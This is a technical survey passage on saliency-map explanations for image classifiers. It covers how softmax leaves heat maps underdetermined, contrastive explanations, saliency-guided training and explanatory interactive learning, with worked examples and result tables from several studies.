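$$L_{\text{BCE}} = -\log \sigma(f_t) - \sum_{k \neq t} \log\big(1 - \sigma(f_k)\big)$$

Cross-entropy only requires the horse logit to exceed the others, while binary cross-entropy requires it to be high and all the others to be low.

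Gairola and colleagues chose saliency methods from several families. These included LRP, input times gradient, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and Score-CAM. Score-CAM is a perturbation method, but it belongs partly with Grad-CAM because it takes its masks from the network's own feature maps. None of these methods was used in training, so all of them are held out.

The frozen backbone computes the same features for both models, so any difference in the maps comes from how each final layer weights those features. The weights may differ greatly. A better map could therefore mean that the model uses better evidence, or that the same evidence is easier to see in the map.

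### The grid and energy pointing games

Two localisation scores carry most of the results. Both use only the positive part of the importance at each pixel $p$, written $A^+(p)$.

The grid pointing game is the earlier test with tiled photographs. The score is the share of positive importance in the cell that shows the class being explained:

$$\text{grid score} = \frac{\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{cell}} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{grid}} A^+(p)}$$

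The energy pointing game is the ordinary localisation score, for a single photograph with a box around the object:

$$\text{energy score} = \frac{\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{box}} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{image}} A^+(p)}$$

The two games measure different things. Suppose a method highlights every animal in the picture equally, whichever class it has to explain. Its energy score would be close to perfect on a photograph of one horse, but it would score about 25% on a grid of four different animals of similar size, the same as a map that spreads importance evenly. The grid game therefore mainly tests class-specificity, meaning how much the map for one class differs from the maps for others. It is less realistic, because a backbone trained on single photographs has processed few grids.

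### Localisation results

The largest gains that Gairola and colleagues report are for LRP. The table gives grid scores on ImageNet.

| Backbone | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19% | 51% | 32 points |
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% | 18 points |
| DINO | 52% | 92% | 40 points |

These are large effects for a change to one layer. Gairola and colleagues also conclude that the training of the final layer matters more than the pre-training of the backbone, but the four LRP results don't show this. The backbones differ by up to 33 points with cross-entropy and up to 41 with binary cross-entropy, so the choice of backbone matters about as much as the choice of loss. The table does show that comparing backbones can be misleading if their final layers were trained with different losses.

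The study also covers vision transformers, using explanation methods built for them, including a version of LRP. This matters for the claim that the improvement is explanation-agnostic, because transformers, unlike convolutional networks, mix information between distant patches. It adds less evidence about separate families of explanation methods, since the transformer version of LRP still passes a score backward from a logit.

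### Where the gains are inconsistent

The only backbones on which input times gradient and Grad-CAM improved consistently have a B-cos architecture. Each unit in such a network multiplies its usual weighted sum by a measure of how well the input lines up with the weights:

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = |\cos(x, w)|^{B-1} \; \hat{w} \cdot x$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, $\cos(x, w)$ is the cosine of the angle between input and weights, and $B$ is a constant. With $B = 1$ the unit is linear. With a larger $B$, it responds strongly only to inputs nearly aligned with its weights, so training pushes the weights to resemble patterns relevant to the task. For any one image, the network is equivalent to multiplying the input by a single matrix, whose rows give exact contributions to each logit.

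This suggests why input times gradient benefits on B-cos backbones. In a conventional network, the gradient passes through many layers and is noisy by the time it reaches the pixels, and a new final layer doesn't remove that noise. Grad-CAM stops before most of those layers, so this noise can't explain its uneven results.

Gairola and colleagues also replaced the single final layer with heads of several layers. Heads made of B-cos layers improved localisation. Heads made of conventional layers raised the energy score on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with marked objects, but lowered the grid score on ImageNet. These conventional heads may pick out objects better but separate the classes less well. The results can't confirm this because the two scores were measured on different datasets.

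Oh and Noh (2025) found similar limits in a separate experiment, reported in *Beyond Softmax*. They also froze the backbone and trained a new head with binary cross-entropy, and kept the old head for the predictions. They tested Grad-CAM and its relatives, including plain CAM, which weights the feature maps by the final layer's weights. Their method also sets all negative weights to zero when drawing the new maps. The table shows how often a box drawn around the heat map overlapped enough with the true box on ImageNet.

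| Network and method | Softmax head | New head | New head, negative weights set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CAM | 59.54% | 53.92% | 59.57% |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 49.02% | 56.90% | 59.43% |
| ResNet-50, CAM | 60.80% | 50.22% | 62.68% |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 55.28% | 54.60% | 53.61% |

The new head alone made three of the four scores worse. Removing negative weights improved both CAM scores, but this changes the saliency method, not the model. Oh and Noh did not test the softmax head with its negative weights removed, so the loss may have contributed little to the two CAM gains.

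The weighting of positive and negative examples in the loss also mattered. With 1,000 classes, every photograph is a positive example for one class and a negative example for the other 999. The Grad-CAM score on VGG-16 was 59.43% when Oh and Noh weighted positive examples 999 to 1, but fell to 12.45% when they weighted both equally. Binary cross-entropy can therefore help or badly hurt the same method, depending on the weighting.

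### Why softmax leaves the maps undetermined

The explanation that Gairola and colleagues propose starts from the softmax formula. Adding the same number $c$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by $e^c$, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{f_k + c}}{\sum_j e^{f_j + c}} = \frac{e^c \, e^{f_k}}{e^c \sum_j e^{f_j}} = p_k$$

Adding the same vector $v$ to the weights of every class changes each logit from $f_k$ to $(w_k + v) \cdot z = f_k + v \cdot z$. The extra term $v \cdot z$ depends on the photograph but is the same for all classes, so the probabilities and the cross-entropy loss don't change. But a heat map for class $k$ shows how the features contribute to that class's logit, and those contributions now depend on $v$.

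In an example with two features, the object feature has value 3 and the background feature has value 1. Class 1, the correct one, has weights (1, 0), and class 2 has weights (0, 1). Adding the vector (0, 5) to both classes' weights gives each class a large weight on the background.

| | Original weights | After adding (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of class 1 and class 2 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 5) and (0, 6) |
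| Logits | 3 and 1 | 8 and 6 |
| Probability of class 1 | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Binary cross-entropy | 1.36 | 6.00 |
| Contributions to logit 1 (object, background) | (3, 0) | (3, 5) |
| Object's share of logit 1 | 100% | 37.5% |

Cross-entropy is the same for both layers, but binary cross-entropy differs because the second layer assigns a very high probability to class 2 being present.

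The effect can be very large in real networks. The two equivalent layers that Gairola and colleagues constructed have LRP grid scores of 65.7% and 11.9%. This 54-point difference is larger than any gain in the table of LRP results.

Minimizing binary cross-entropy does not necessarily put the importance on the object. In the example, adding a shared vector can lower the loss to 0.63 at best, and both (0, −2) and (−1, 1) achieve this. The first vector gives class 1 the contributions (3, −2), with all the positive importance on the object, while the second gives (0, 1), with all of it on the background. Determining which vector is better requires other photographs with different mixtures of object and background. If most horse pictures carried a source tag, using the tag would lower binary cross-entropy, just as it lowers cross-entropy.

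Although the class weight vectors can share a large component like (0, 5), cross-entropy training does not push them towards one. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $w_k$ is $(p_k - y_k)\,z$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. The probabilities and the $y_k$ both add up to 1, so these gradients cancel when summed over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the average of the class weight vectors. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks this average towards zero. Optimisers that scale each weight's step separately can change the average, because the steps may no longer cancel.

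The choice of loss may matter so much because the pointing games count only positive importance, so scores depend on where the map's zero level lies. In a cross-entropy layer whose average weight vector is zero, a region counts as positive for "horse" if it supports that class more than it supports the average class. A cow in the next cell of the grid may well do so. Binary cross-entropy trains the horse logit to be low when there is a cow and no horse, which should make the cow's features count against "horse". This would fit the remark by Gairola and colleagues that positive and negative attributions from softmax layers are not calibrated.

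Neither account explains the exceptions well. In a network whose final layer takes averaged feature maps as input, Grad-CAM's weights are proportional to the class weights, so a shared vector or a wrong zero level affects it directly. Grad-CAM should therefore be among the methods that benefit most reliably.

### Earlier cases of equal predictions and unequal maps

The same ambiguity affects gradients at the pixels. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) add an arbitrary function $g(x)$ of the image to every logit. The probabilities don't change, but the gradient of each logit becomes $\nabla f_k(x) + \nabla g(x)$, which can be made to look like any image. The gradient of the loss doesn't change, because $g$ cancels. They go further than Gairola and colleagues and advise against using the gradients of single logits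 to interpret classifiers at all.

They also object to deletion tests that measure the change in a logit, because $g$ affects that change too. They recommend measuring probabilities or accuracy instead. The same objection applies to the single-deletion score.

Ordinary gradient maps show recognisable objects, which is odd if the logits could contain anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, and that the maps reflect this hidden model. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on small photographs in 100 classes, with penalties that improved or damaged the hidden model. They then deleted the pixels that each network's gradients ranked lowest and measured accuracy. Gradients from the improved networks were better at identifying pixels that could be deleted with little loss of accuracy.

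A second version of the test used each network's gradients to choose which pixels to delete, but always measured the accuracy of the ordinary network. The improved networks' gradients predicted the ordinary network's behaviour better than its own gradients did. A map can evidently score well on a model it was not computed from, so a higher deletion score after retraining does not necessarily mean that the new map describes the new model in particular any better.

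*Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that softmax training does not push the shared part of the logits to vary systematically with the image. Yet it found that changing an image's brightness shifted the logits in an adversarially trained network. A map of a single logit could pick up such effects, though they reveal little about the class.

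Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, made two networks give the same predictions by changing the input instead. The first network classified images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. For the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the biases in the first layer to compensate, so everything after that layer stayed the same. For a single pixel with value 1, weight 2 and no bias, the output is 2 and input times gradient gives the pixel a score of 2. After the shift, the pixel is 0, the bias is 2 and the output is still 2, but the score is 0.

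The plain gradient was the same for both networks, but input times gradient, LRP, and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline differed. Integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline stayed the same, because the value for black shifts along with the picture, but it changed when Kindermans and colleagues used a patterned shift. With a shift based on a drawing of a cat, they made several methods display a cat as the explanation for a digit.

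Shifting the logits changes the plain gradient's map, but shifting the input does not. The map from integrated gradients with a black baseline also changes when the logits are shifted, but it is unaffected by one kind of input shift. The digit networks receive different numbers as input, so someone could argue that they are different functions and should have different maps. That argument doesn't apply to the softmax case, where the networks receive the same photograph and output the same probabilities.

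### What "better" means here

In the worked example, the maps (3, 0) and (3, 5) sum exactly to their logits, 3 and 8. Deleting the background feature leaves the first logit unchanged and lowers the second by 5, which matches the maps. The map with 37.5% of its importance on the object therefore describes its logit as faithfully as the map with 100%.

The maps differ in how well they explain the choice of class. In the second layer, the background contributes 5 to class 1 and 6 to class 2. A user who sees the map for class 1 would conclude that the background is the main reason for the classification, when it is weak evidence for class 2. The first layer's map doesn't lead to that mistake, although it isn't entirely right about the choice either. Deleting the background raises the probability of class 1 from 88.1% to 95.3% in both layers, but neither map shows any evidence against class 1.

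The gain in the grid game thus means that the explanations are more class-specific. They may also be more faithful, but the localisation scores don't establish that. The deletion tests that Gairola and colleagues ran are the natural check for faithfulness, and their results were mixed. The two models' deletion curves are also hard to compare, because a softmax probability can fall when another class's logit rises, while a sigmoid probability depends only on its own logit. Some of the difference between the curves would therefore remain even if the two models' maps were equally good.

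Gairola and colleagues also measured sparsity and complexity (how widely a map spreads its importance). These scores can't settle the question, because a shared vector can worsen them without changing any prediction, and removing it can improve them. Adding (0, 5), for example, turned a map with all its importance on one feature into a map with importance on both.

Oh and Noh report a different test of the maps against the model's behaviour. They multiply the photograph by its heat map, which darkens the dim regions, and record how much the model's confidence drops. On photographs of cars, the average drop with Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 was 29.53% with the softmax head and 3.66% with the new one. A smaller drop does not necessarily mean a more faithful map, because a map that is bright everywhere leaves the photograph intact and causes no drop. The new head also made the drop larger in some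 other cases, such as with CAM on VGG-16, where it rose from 31.45% to 43.58% on the same car photographs.

The five methods provide less independent support than five unrelated methods would. On the ResNet-50, Grad-CAM and a variant called XGrad-CAM had the same scores as each other, both before and after the change, on the car photographs and on a set of bird photographs.

LIME guards against shared vectors only if it explains a probability. If it explains the logit, a shared vector affects it just as it affects LRP, so LIME's improvement isn't separate evidence.

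### Contrastive explanations

A map for the difference between two logits removes the ambiguity without any retraining. Whatever vector $v$ the classes share, it cancels:

$$f_1 - f_2 = (w_1 + v) \cdot z - (w_2 + v) \cdot z = (w_1 - w_2) \cdot z$$

In the worked example, the difference between the two classes' maps is (3, 0) − (0, 1) = (3, −1) for the original layer and (3, 5) − (0, 6) = (3, −1) for the other. The contributions add up to 2, so the probability of class 1 is $\sigma(2)$, or 88.1%. The background's contribution is −1, and deleting the background does make class 1 more likely. These difference maps are called contrastive explanations because they explain why the model chose one class rather than another.

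Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, proved the general version for HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM whose maps add up exactly to the logits. Adding the same grid of numbers to every class's HiResCAM map doesn't change the prediction, whatever the numbers are. It also leaves the differences between class maps unchanged, and together these differences determine the probability of every class. HiResCAM maps divide each logit among the cells of the final feature grid. Each cell can draw on a wide area of the photograph, so a cell can have no importance even if the pixels underneath it had an effect.

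With more than two classes, someone has to decide what to compare with. In 2022, Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, considered three options: subtracting the average map of all other classes, subtracting the map of the strongest rival, or subtracting a weighted average in which likelier classes count more. They favoured the weighted version,

$$\phi^t_{\text{weighted}} = \phi^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \, \phi^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{f_s}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{f_k}}$$

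where $\phi^s$ is the ordinary map for class $s$. For gradient methods, this equals the gradient of the softmax probability up to a constant:

$$\nabla p_t = p_t (1 - p_t) \Big( \nabla f_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \nabla f_s \Big)$$

So a user can produce the contrastive map by running the same software on the probability instead of the logit. Wang and Wang complain that researchers often don't say which of the two they explained. One option in *DiffGradCAM* (2025) also produces the weighted version. It subtracts a smooth maximum of the rival logits from the target logit before applying Grad-CAM, and the gradient of that smooth maximum is the same weighted average.

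Given a photograph of a black-footed albatross, the network assigned a probability of 0.73 to another seabird, the northern fulmar, and 0.22 to the albatross. Wang and Wang then blurred the regions that counted against the albatross. With ordinary Grad-CAM, the albatross's probability dropped below 0.05, because the two birds' maps were so similar that the blurring removed evidence for both. With the contrastive version, the albatross's probability rose to 0.84.

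*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeated the main experiments and largely confirmed the results, although the reviewers found an error in one equation and couldn't match the appearance of the published heat maps. On bird photographs with two plausible classes, the second class had an average relative probability of 0.288. When the reviewers blurred everything except the regions that favoured that class, its probability rose to 0.461 if they used ordinary Grad-CAM to find the regions and 0.759 if they used the contrastive version.

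These tests measure probabilities, which favors maps that explain probabilities. Eriksson and colleagues also tested nine networks by changing pixels slightly in the direction each map indicated. Changes based on contrastive maps that used the strongest rival or the weighted average raised the probability and the accuracy, while changes based on ordinary gradients raised the logit, which is the quantity those gradients explain.

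In the reproduction, subtracting the average of all the other classes' maps barely changed the original Grad-CAM maps. If the classes had shared a large common component, the average would have contained it, and subtracting it would have changed the maps a great deal. The result comes from one VGG-16 trained with weight decay, but it is what one would expect if cross-entropy training leaves the shared vector small. It suggests that the improvements from retraining with binary cross-entropy come less from removing a shared vector than from separating classes that resemble each other.

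*CASE* (2025) measured how much the brightest regions of two classes' saliency maps overlap on the same photograph. Most of the five Grad-CAM-like methods it tested failed to distinguish between competing classes, even when the classes had little in common. Its remedy, also contrastive, removes the part of a class's gradient that is shared with classes the network often confuses it with.

Contrast has drawbacks, however. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) used a trigger planted in the training images to establish which pixels controlled the output. It found that explaining logits could localise the trigger better than explaining probabilities, though the gap shrank as the number of classes grew. Subtracting other classes' maps can also erase evidence that matters. If a horse and a zebra both have hooves, the hooves disappear from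 the map of horse against zebra, even though the model relies on them to rule out a car.

Contrast does not remove every ambiguity either. In the digit experiment, the input shift multiplies the gradient of a logit difference just as it multiplies the gradient of a single logit, so contrastive input times gradient would still change. Srinivas and Fleuret also point out that a ripple too small to affect the loss noticeably can have a steep slope, so two models with almost the same loss everywhere can have very different loss gradients.

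It would be useful to add contrastive maps to the final-layer experiment. Comparing the cross-entropy layer scored with contrastive maps to the binary cross-entropy layer scored with ordinary maps would help separate the effect of the new loss on the model from the effect of explaining why the model favours one class over others. If contrastive maps closed most of the gap between 52% and 92% for LRP on DINO, there would be little reason to retrain the layer just to improve its heat maps.

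## Training with saliency-guided masking

Saliency-guided training uses a saliency method at every training step, unlike the final-layer experiments, which changed the heat maps without using one in training. Ismail, Corrada Bravo and Feizi introduced it in 2021 in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*. The procedure finds the input features with the smallest gradients, masks them, and penalises the network if its output changes. A network whose output doesn't depend on these features should have less noise in its gradient maps.

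Ismail and colleagues applied the procedure to images, text and time series, using recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks. They reported that it made models significantly more interpretable without reducing predictive performance. Researchers who later used it as a baseline for their own methods report much less consistent results.

### One training step

For a training example $x$ with true class $y$, the procedure works as follows:

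1. Compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to every input feature.
2. Replace the $k$ features with the smallest absolute gradients by a filler value, such as zero, to make a masked copy $\tilde{x}$.
3. Run the network on both versions.
4. Update the weights to reduce the loss

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(x, y) + \lambda \sum_c p_c(x) \log \frac{p_c(x)}{p_c(\tilde{x})}$$

The first term is cross-entropy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities for the original and the masked input, which is zero only if the probabilities are the same. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

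In a small example, the logit for class 1 is a weighted sum of four features, and the logit for class 2 is always 0. Class 1 is correct, two features are masked, $\lambda$ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Feature | Value | Weight (= gradient) | Contribution to the logit | Weight after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.016 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.984 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.095 |
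| 4 | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.291 |

The logit is 2.4, so class 1 has a probability of 91.7%. Features 3 and 4 have the smallest gradients, and masking them lowers the logit to 1.0 and the probability to 73.1%. Cross-entropy is 0.087 and the divergence is 0.110. The update shrinks the weights of both masked features. With cross-entropy alone, the same step would have raised the weight of feature 4 to 0.333.

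Feature 4 contributed more to the logit than any feature except the first, but the procedure masked it because its gradient was small. The gradient map was a poor guide to the features' contributions in this model, and training made the map more accurate by reducing feature 4's contribution. Saliency-guided training therefore changes the model to fit the map. This can help people who use gradient maps, but it also means that the choice of saliency method affects what the model learns. Ranking by input times gradient, for example, would have masked features 2 and 3 instead.

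The loss also does not reward the network for using sensible evidence. If a horse classifier has its largest gradients on a source tag in the corner of the photograph, the procedure will mask parts of the horse and train the network to classify the image without them. The resulting saliency map would show the tag cleanly and faithfully, but the classifier would be worse.

Variants mostly change how the procedure picks the features to mask. *AttnGen* (2026), which classifies DNA sequences, takes importance scores from an attention mechanism, because computing gradients at every step requires extra backward passes and can make training unstable. *Resource-efficient medical image classification for edge devices* (2025) uses adaptive masking.

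### A faster fall on handwritten digits

In *SaliencyDecor*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026) combined saliency-guided training with a step that removes correlations between a network's internal features. They compared this method with ordinary and saliency-guided training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They removed pixels according to their saliency scores and measured the area under the accuracy curve, which is smaller when accuracy falls faster. The area was 5,353 for ordinary training, 4,459 for saliency-guided training and 3,707 for their method.

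Karkehabadi and colleagues conclude that the maps identify the important features more precisely, but the curves could also arise because the network relies on fewer features. Suppose the ordinary network can recognise a digit from either of two strokes. When the top-ranked stroke is removed, it can still use the other, so its accuracy holds up. A network trained to do without low-gradient features may use only one stroke and fail as soon as that stroke is removed. The second network would then get the better deletion score even if each map were equally accurate about its own network.

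A network with fewer features to fall back on may also be more sensitive to pixel removal in any order. A random-removal curve would help check this, but the comparison doesn't include one. The breast MRI study showed that such a baseline can vary considerably even for a single classifier.

The ablations, experiments that leave out or vary one part of a method, report only classification accuracy, so they don't show which part of the method improved the heat maps. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 94.59% accuracy with ordinary training, 92.77% with saliency-guided training, 81.40% with decorrelation alone and 95.12% with the combined method.

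### When the training resembles the test

Saliency-guided training penalises the same change in output that a deletion test measures when it removes the lowest-scoring pixels first. If the test ranks pixels by their gradients, a better score shows that the optimisation worked, but it is weak evidence that the heat maps became more useful in any other way.

Removing the highest-scoring pixels first resembles the training less than removing the lowest-scoring pixels first. During training, the network saw many images without their low-gradient pixels but none without their high-gradient ones. If its output drops sharply when the high-gradient pixels are removed, the cause may be the lost evidence or the unfamiliar kind of image. A score that combines both orders of removal therefore rewards the network for stable output on a familiar kind of image and for a sharp drop on an unfamiliar kind.

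Testing with a different saliency method removes only part of the overlap between training and test. Integrated gradients is held out from training but belongs to the same family as the plain gradient. LIME belongs to a different family, but it relies on how the network responds to missing parts of the input, which the training directly changed. A gain in LIME's deletion score would therefore be less independent of the training than it appears in the methods-by-models table.

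Retraining after deletion, as in ROAR, avoids the overlap but tests new networks instead of the original one. If the saliency-guided network uses one stroke of a digit and its map correctly shows that stroke, a retrained network can still classify the digit from another stroke, so the accurate map would get a poor score.

The cleanest test uses data built so that only certain features determine the class. Researchers can then compare a heat map directly with those features, without deleting parts of the input. They still have to check that the network uses all of those features, because it may need only some of them to classify the inputs correctly.

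### Random masking as a control

The obvious control is a network trained with randomly chosen features masked, using the same architecture, filler value, number of masked features and penalty as the saliency-guided network. Comparing it with an ordinary network would measure the effect of masking, and comparing it with the saliency-guided network would measure the effect of choosing features by their gradients.

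Random masks and gradient masks may differ in shape, because random pixels are scattered over the picture while low-gradient pixels may cluster in the background. Using another image's gradient mask would match the shape, but MNIST digits sit in the middle of the picture, so that mask would often cover much the same background. It would make sense to include both kinds of random mask, scattered pixels and masks taken from other images.

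Nobody seems to have published this comparison. Brocki and Chung (2023) ran the closest experiment in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*. They trained networks on randomly masked images to make deletion tests more reliable, setting scattered pixels and small squares to zero in half of the training batches. They then removed pixels from test images in two orders, most important first and least important first, and measured the area between the two logit curves, where a larger area is a better score.

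The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 trained on Food101, a set of food photographs. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of an image.

| Saliency method | Ordinary training | Random masking |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| SmoothGrad times input | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| Plain gradient, absolute values | 15.5 | 24.8 |
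| Integrated gradients, absolute values | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 31.2 | 31.3 |

Random masking alone multiplied the score of integrated gradients by almost six, even though the training used no saliency method. If saliency-guided training had produced the same increase, many readers would have credited the gradients. Random masking also lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 81.5%.

The three methods with the largest gains keep the sign of each pixel's score. A negative score marks evidence against the class, so removing those pixels should raise the logit. It did at first in the network trained with random masking, but in the ordinary network the logit fell immediately, probably because removing pixels disturbed the network. Brocki and Chung attribute the gains to a better test rather than better heat maps. The maps may also have improved, since the training changed the networks, but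 the score can't distinguish the two effects.

Their results also suggest that familiarity with missing pixels doesn't explain the MNIST curves. When they removed the most important pixels first, the logits fell more slowly after training with random masking, whereas the accuracy of the saliency-guided network fell faster, although the two experiments used different images, networks and measures. Choosing the masks by gradient seems to have had an additional effect, which could be the loss of reserve evidence, more accurate maps, or both.

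For text, Madsen and colleagues' masked fine-tuning could provide most of the control, but it would need the same penalty on changes in the output. Their test rescores the remaining words after each removal because redundant evidence would otherwise distort the result. Rescoring would be especially helpful if the two kinds of training leave the models with different amounts of redundancy.

### Grad-CAM on photographs

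In *From Attribution to Action* (AAAI 2026), Hong, Chen and colleagues used saliency-guided training as a baseline for their own method. They trained ResNet-18 networks on eight photo datasets and scored the networks' Grad-CAM maps, which is a fairer test of whether the improvement extends beyond the input-gradient family.

The evaluation used two deletion scores. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's confidence when only the highlighted parts of the input remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the highlighted parts are removed, so higher is better.

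| Photographs | Sufficiency, ordinary → guided | Comprehensiveness, ordinary → guided |
|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 17.18 → 17.72 | 15.64 → 18.55 |
| LabelMe | 1.22 → 26.43 | 15.21 → 12.85 |
| Caltech101 | 33.71 → 22.39 | 2.22 → 2.28 |
| SUN09 | 29.42 → 32.87 | 11.20 → 12.36 |
| Wildlife, location 38 | 13.78 → 13.97 | 35.59 → 29.51 |
| Wildlife, location 43 | 13.93 → 12.07 | 43.62 → 39.43 |
| Wildlife, location 46 | 14.03 → 17.37 | 35.74 → 35.36 |
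| Wildlife, location 100 | 19.12 → 16.38 | 36.92 → 29.64 |

Saliency-guided training improved sufficiency on three of the eight datasets and comprehensiveness on three. Both improved only on Caltech101, where the gain in comprehensiveness was tiny. Accuracy was lower on seven datasets, by up to 2.1 percentage points.

These results are hard to reconcile with a general improvement in explanations, but they don't show that the maps got worse. Training with masks can make a network less sensitive to missing parts of the input, which would lower comprehensiveness even if the maps were just as good. The table gives no margins of error, and researchers who propose a new method have little reason to tune a rival method carefully. The jump on LabelMe, from 1.22 to 26.43, is large enough to justify repeating the experiment with several random seeds.

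Hong and colleagues also ran a check that needs no heat map, training each network on one of the first four datasets and testing it on the other three. A network that had stopped using the background should do better when the surroundings change. Saliency-guided training raised accuracy in seven of the 12 combinations. But the networks trained on Caltech101, where both map scores had improved, did worse on all three other datasets, by 5 to 10 percentage points. Evidently, better map scores there did not mean that the networks relied on features that also worked on other datasets.

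### Time series with known answers

It is easier to set up data in which the important points are known with artificial time series than with photographs. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) compares saliency methods for transformers on four artificial datasets and a set of heart recordings. Its main score is the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted points that matter, and recall is the share of important points that the saliency map highlights. Computing this score doesn't involve deleting parts of the input, so training on masked inputs gives a network no direct advantage.

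| Dataset | Integrated gradients | Saliency-guided training with the plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.752 | 0.531 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.576 | 0.573 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.330 | 0.489 |
| LowVar | 0.869 | 0.345 |
| Heart recordings | 0.418 | 0.314 |

Integrated gradients needed no special training and did better than saliency-guided training on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, SeqComb-MV, the saliency-guided network's maps had much higher recall (0.429 against 0.258) but lower precision (0.497 against 0.748). For most of these datasets, then, applying integrated gradients to an ordinary transformer would have worked at least as well as retraining it and using the plain gradient.

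The results for FreqShapes and SeqComb-UV already appeared in *TimeX++* (2024), so the newer table isn't an independent replication. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) also found saliency-guided training competitive on individual measures, such as recall on SeqComb-MV, but less consistent across datasets than newer methods.

The comparison changes both the training and the saliency method, so it can't isolate the effect of the training. To do that, it would need two more columns, one for the plain gradient on an ordinary transformer and one for integrated gradients on a saliency-guided transformer. Training a third transformer with random masks on the same datasets could also test whether choosing the masks by gradient helps.

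## Penalising one method's heat map

Saliency-guided training uses the network's own gradients to choose which pixels to mask. In explanatory interactive learning, a person instead looks at a heat map, marks a region that the model should not be using, and retrains the model with a correction. The correction is usually a penalty on the importance that one saliency method assigns to the marked region.

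In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (XIL stands for explanatory interactive learning), Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) compared six such corrections and judged each with four saliency methods. They concluded that a penalty mainly improves the maps it targets. Their accuracy figures also allow another interpretation, that most of the networks had largely stopped using the marked region and some of the importance the maps still assign to it is an error.

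### Right for the wrong reasons

In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) introduced explanatory interactive learning. The model labels an example and shows a person an explanation, which Teso and Kersting generated with LIME. The person corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the explanation highlights irrelevant evidence, as the horse classifier's did with the source tag, the person marks that evidence as irrelevant.

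Teso and Kersting turn the marks into counterexamples, which are copies of the example that keep its label but replace the marked part with random content, a different value, or content from another example of the same class. Adding them to the training data makes the marked part a poor predictor of the label. The person uses LIME to find the problem, but LIME is not part of the loss.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had already put a correction into the loss itself. Their method, RRR, penalises the input gradient at marked pixels. For one image, the loss is

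$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_d \Big( M_d \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d} \sum_k \log p_k \Big)^2$$

plus the usual penalty on large weights. The mask $M_d$ is 1 at marked pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. With $K$ classes and logits $f_k$, the derivative in the brackets equals

$$K \Big( \frac{1}{K} \sum_k \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_d} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_d} \Big)$$

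When the network is nearly certain of one class, the second sum is close to the gradient of that class's logit. The penalty then depends mostly on how much marked pixels change the difference between the winning logit and the average logit. A pixel that moves every logit equally adds nothing to the penalty.

### The six corrections

| Correction | Use of the marked region | Saliency method in the loss |
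|---|---|---|
| RRR | Penalises importance there | Input gradients |
| RRR-G | Penalises importance there | Grad-CAM |
| RBR | Penalises importance there | Influence functions times input gradients |
| CDEP | Penalises importance there | Contextual decomposition |
| HINT | Rewards importance on the object instead | Grad-CAM |
| Counterexamples | Randomises the region in extra training images | None |

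*Making Deep Neural Networks Right for the Right Scientific Reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) introduced RRR-G. RBR uses influence functions, which estimate how altering a training image would change the trained network. RBR's penalty multiplies this influence by the input gradient, so input gradients are not a truly held-out test of RBR.

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh et al., 2019) introduced CDEP. Contextual decomposition splits a logit into a part that comes from a chosen group of pixels and a remainder, and carries both through the network layer by layer. CDEP takes the marked pixels as the group and pushes their part towards zero. It needs no input gradients, whereas RRR must differentiate through a gradient, which more than doubles the memory required.

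### DecoyMNIST and the wrong-reason score

Ross and colleagues built DecoyMNIST, a dataset whose misleading evidence is known in advance. Each image of a handwritten digit has a 4-by-4-pixel grey square in a random corner. In the training images, the square's shade is $255 - 25y$, where $y$ is the digit, so a 0 comes with a white square and a 9 with a very dark one. In the test images, the shade is random.

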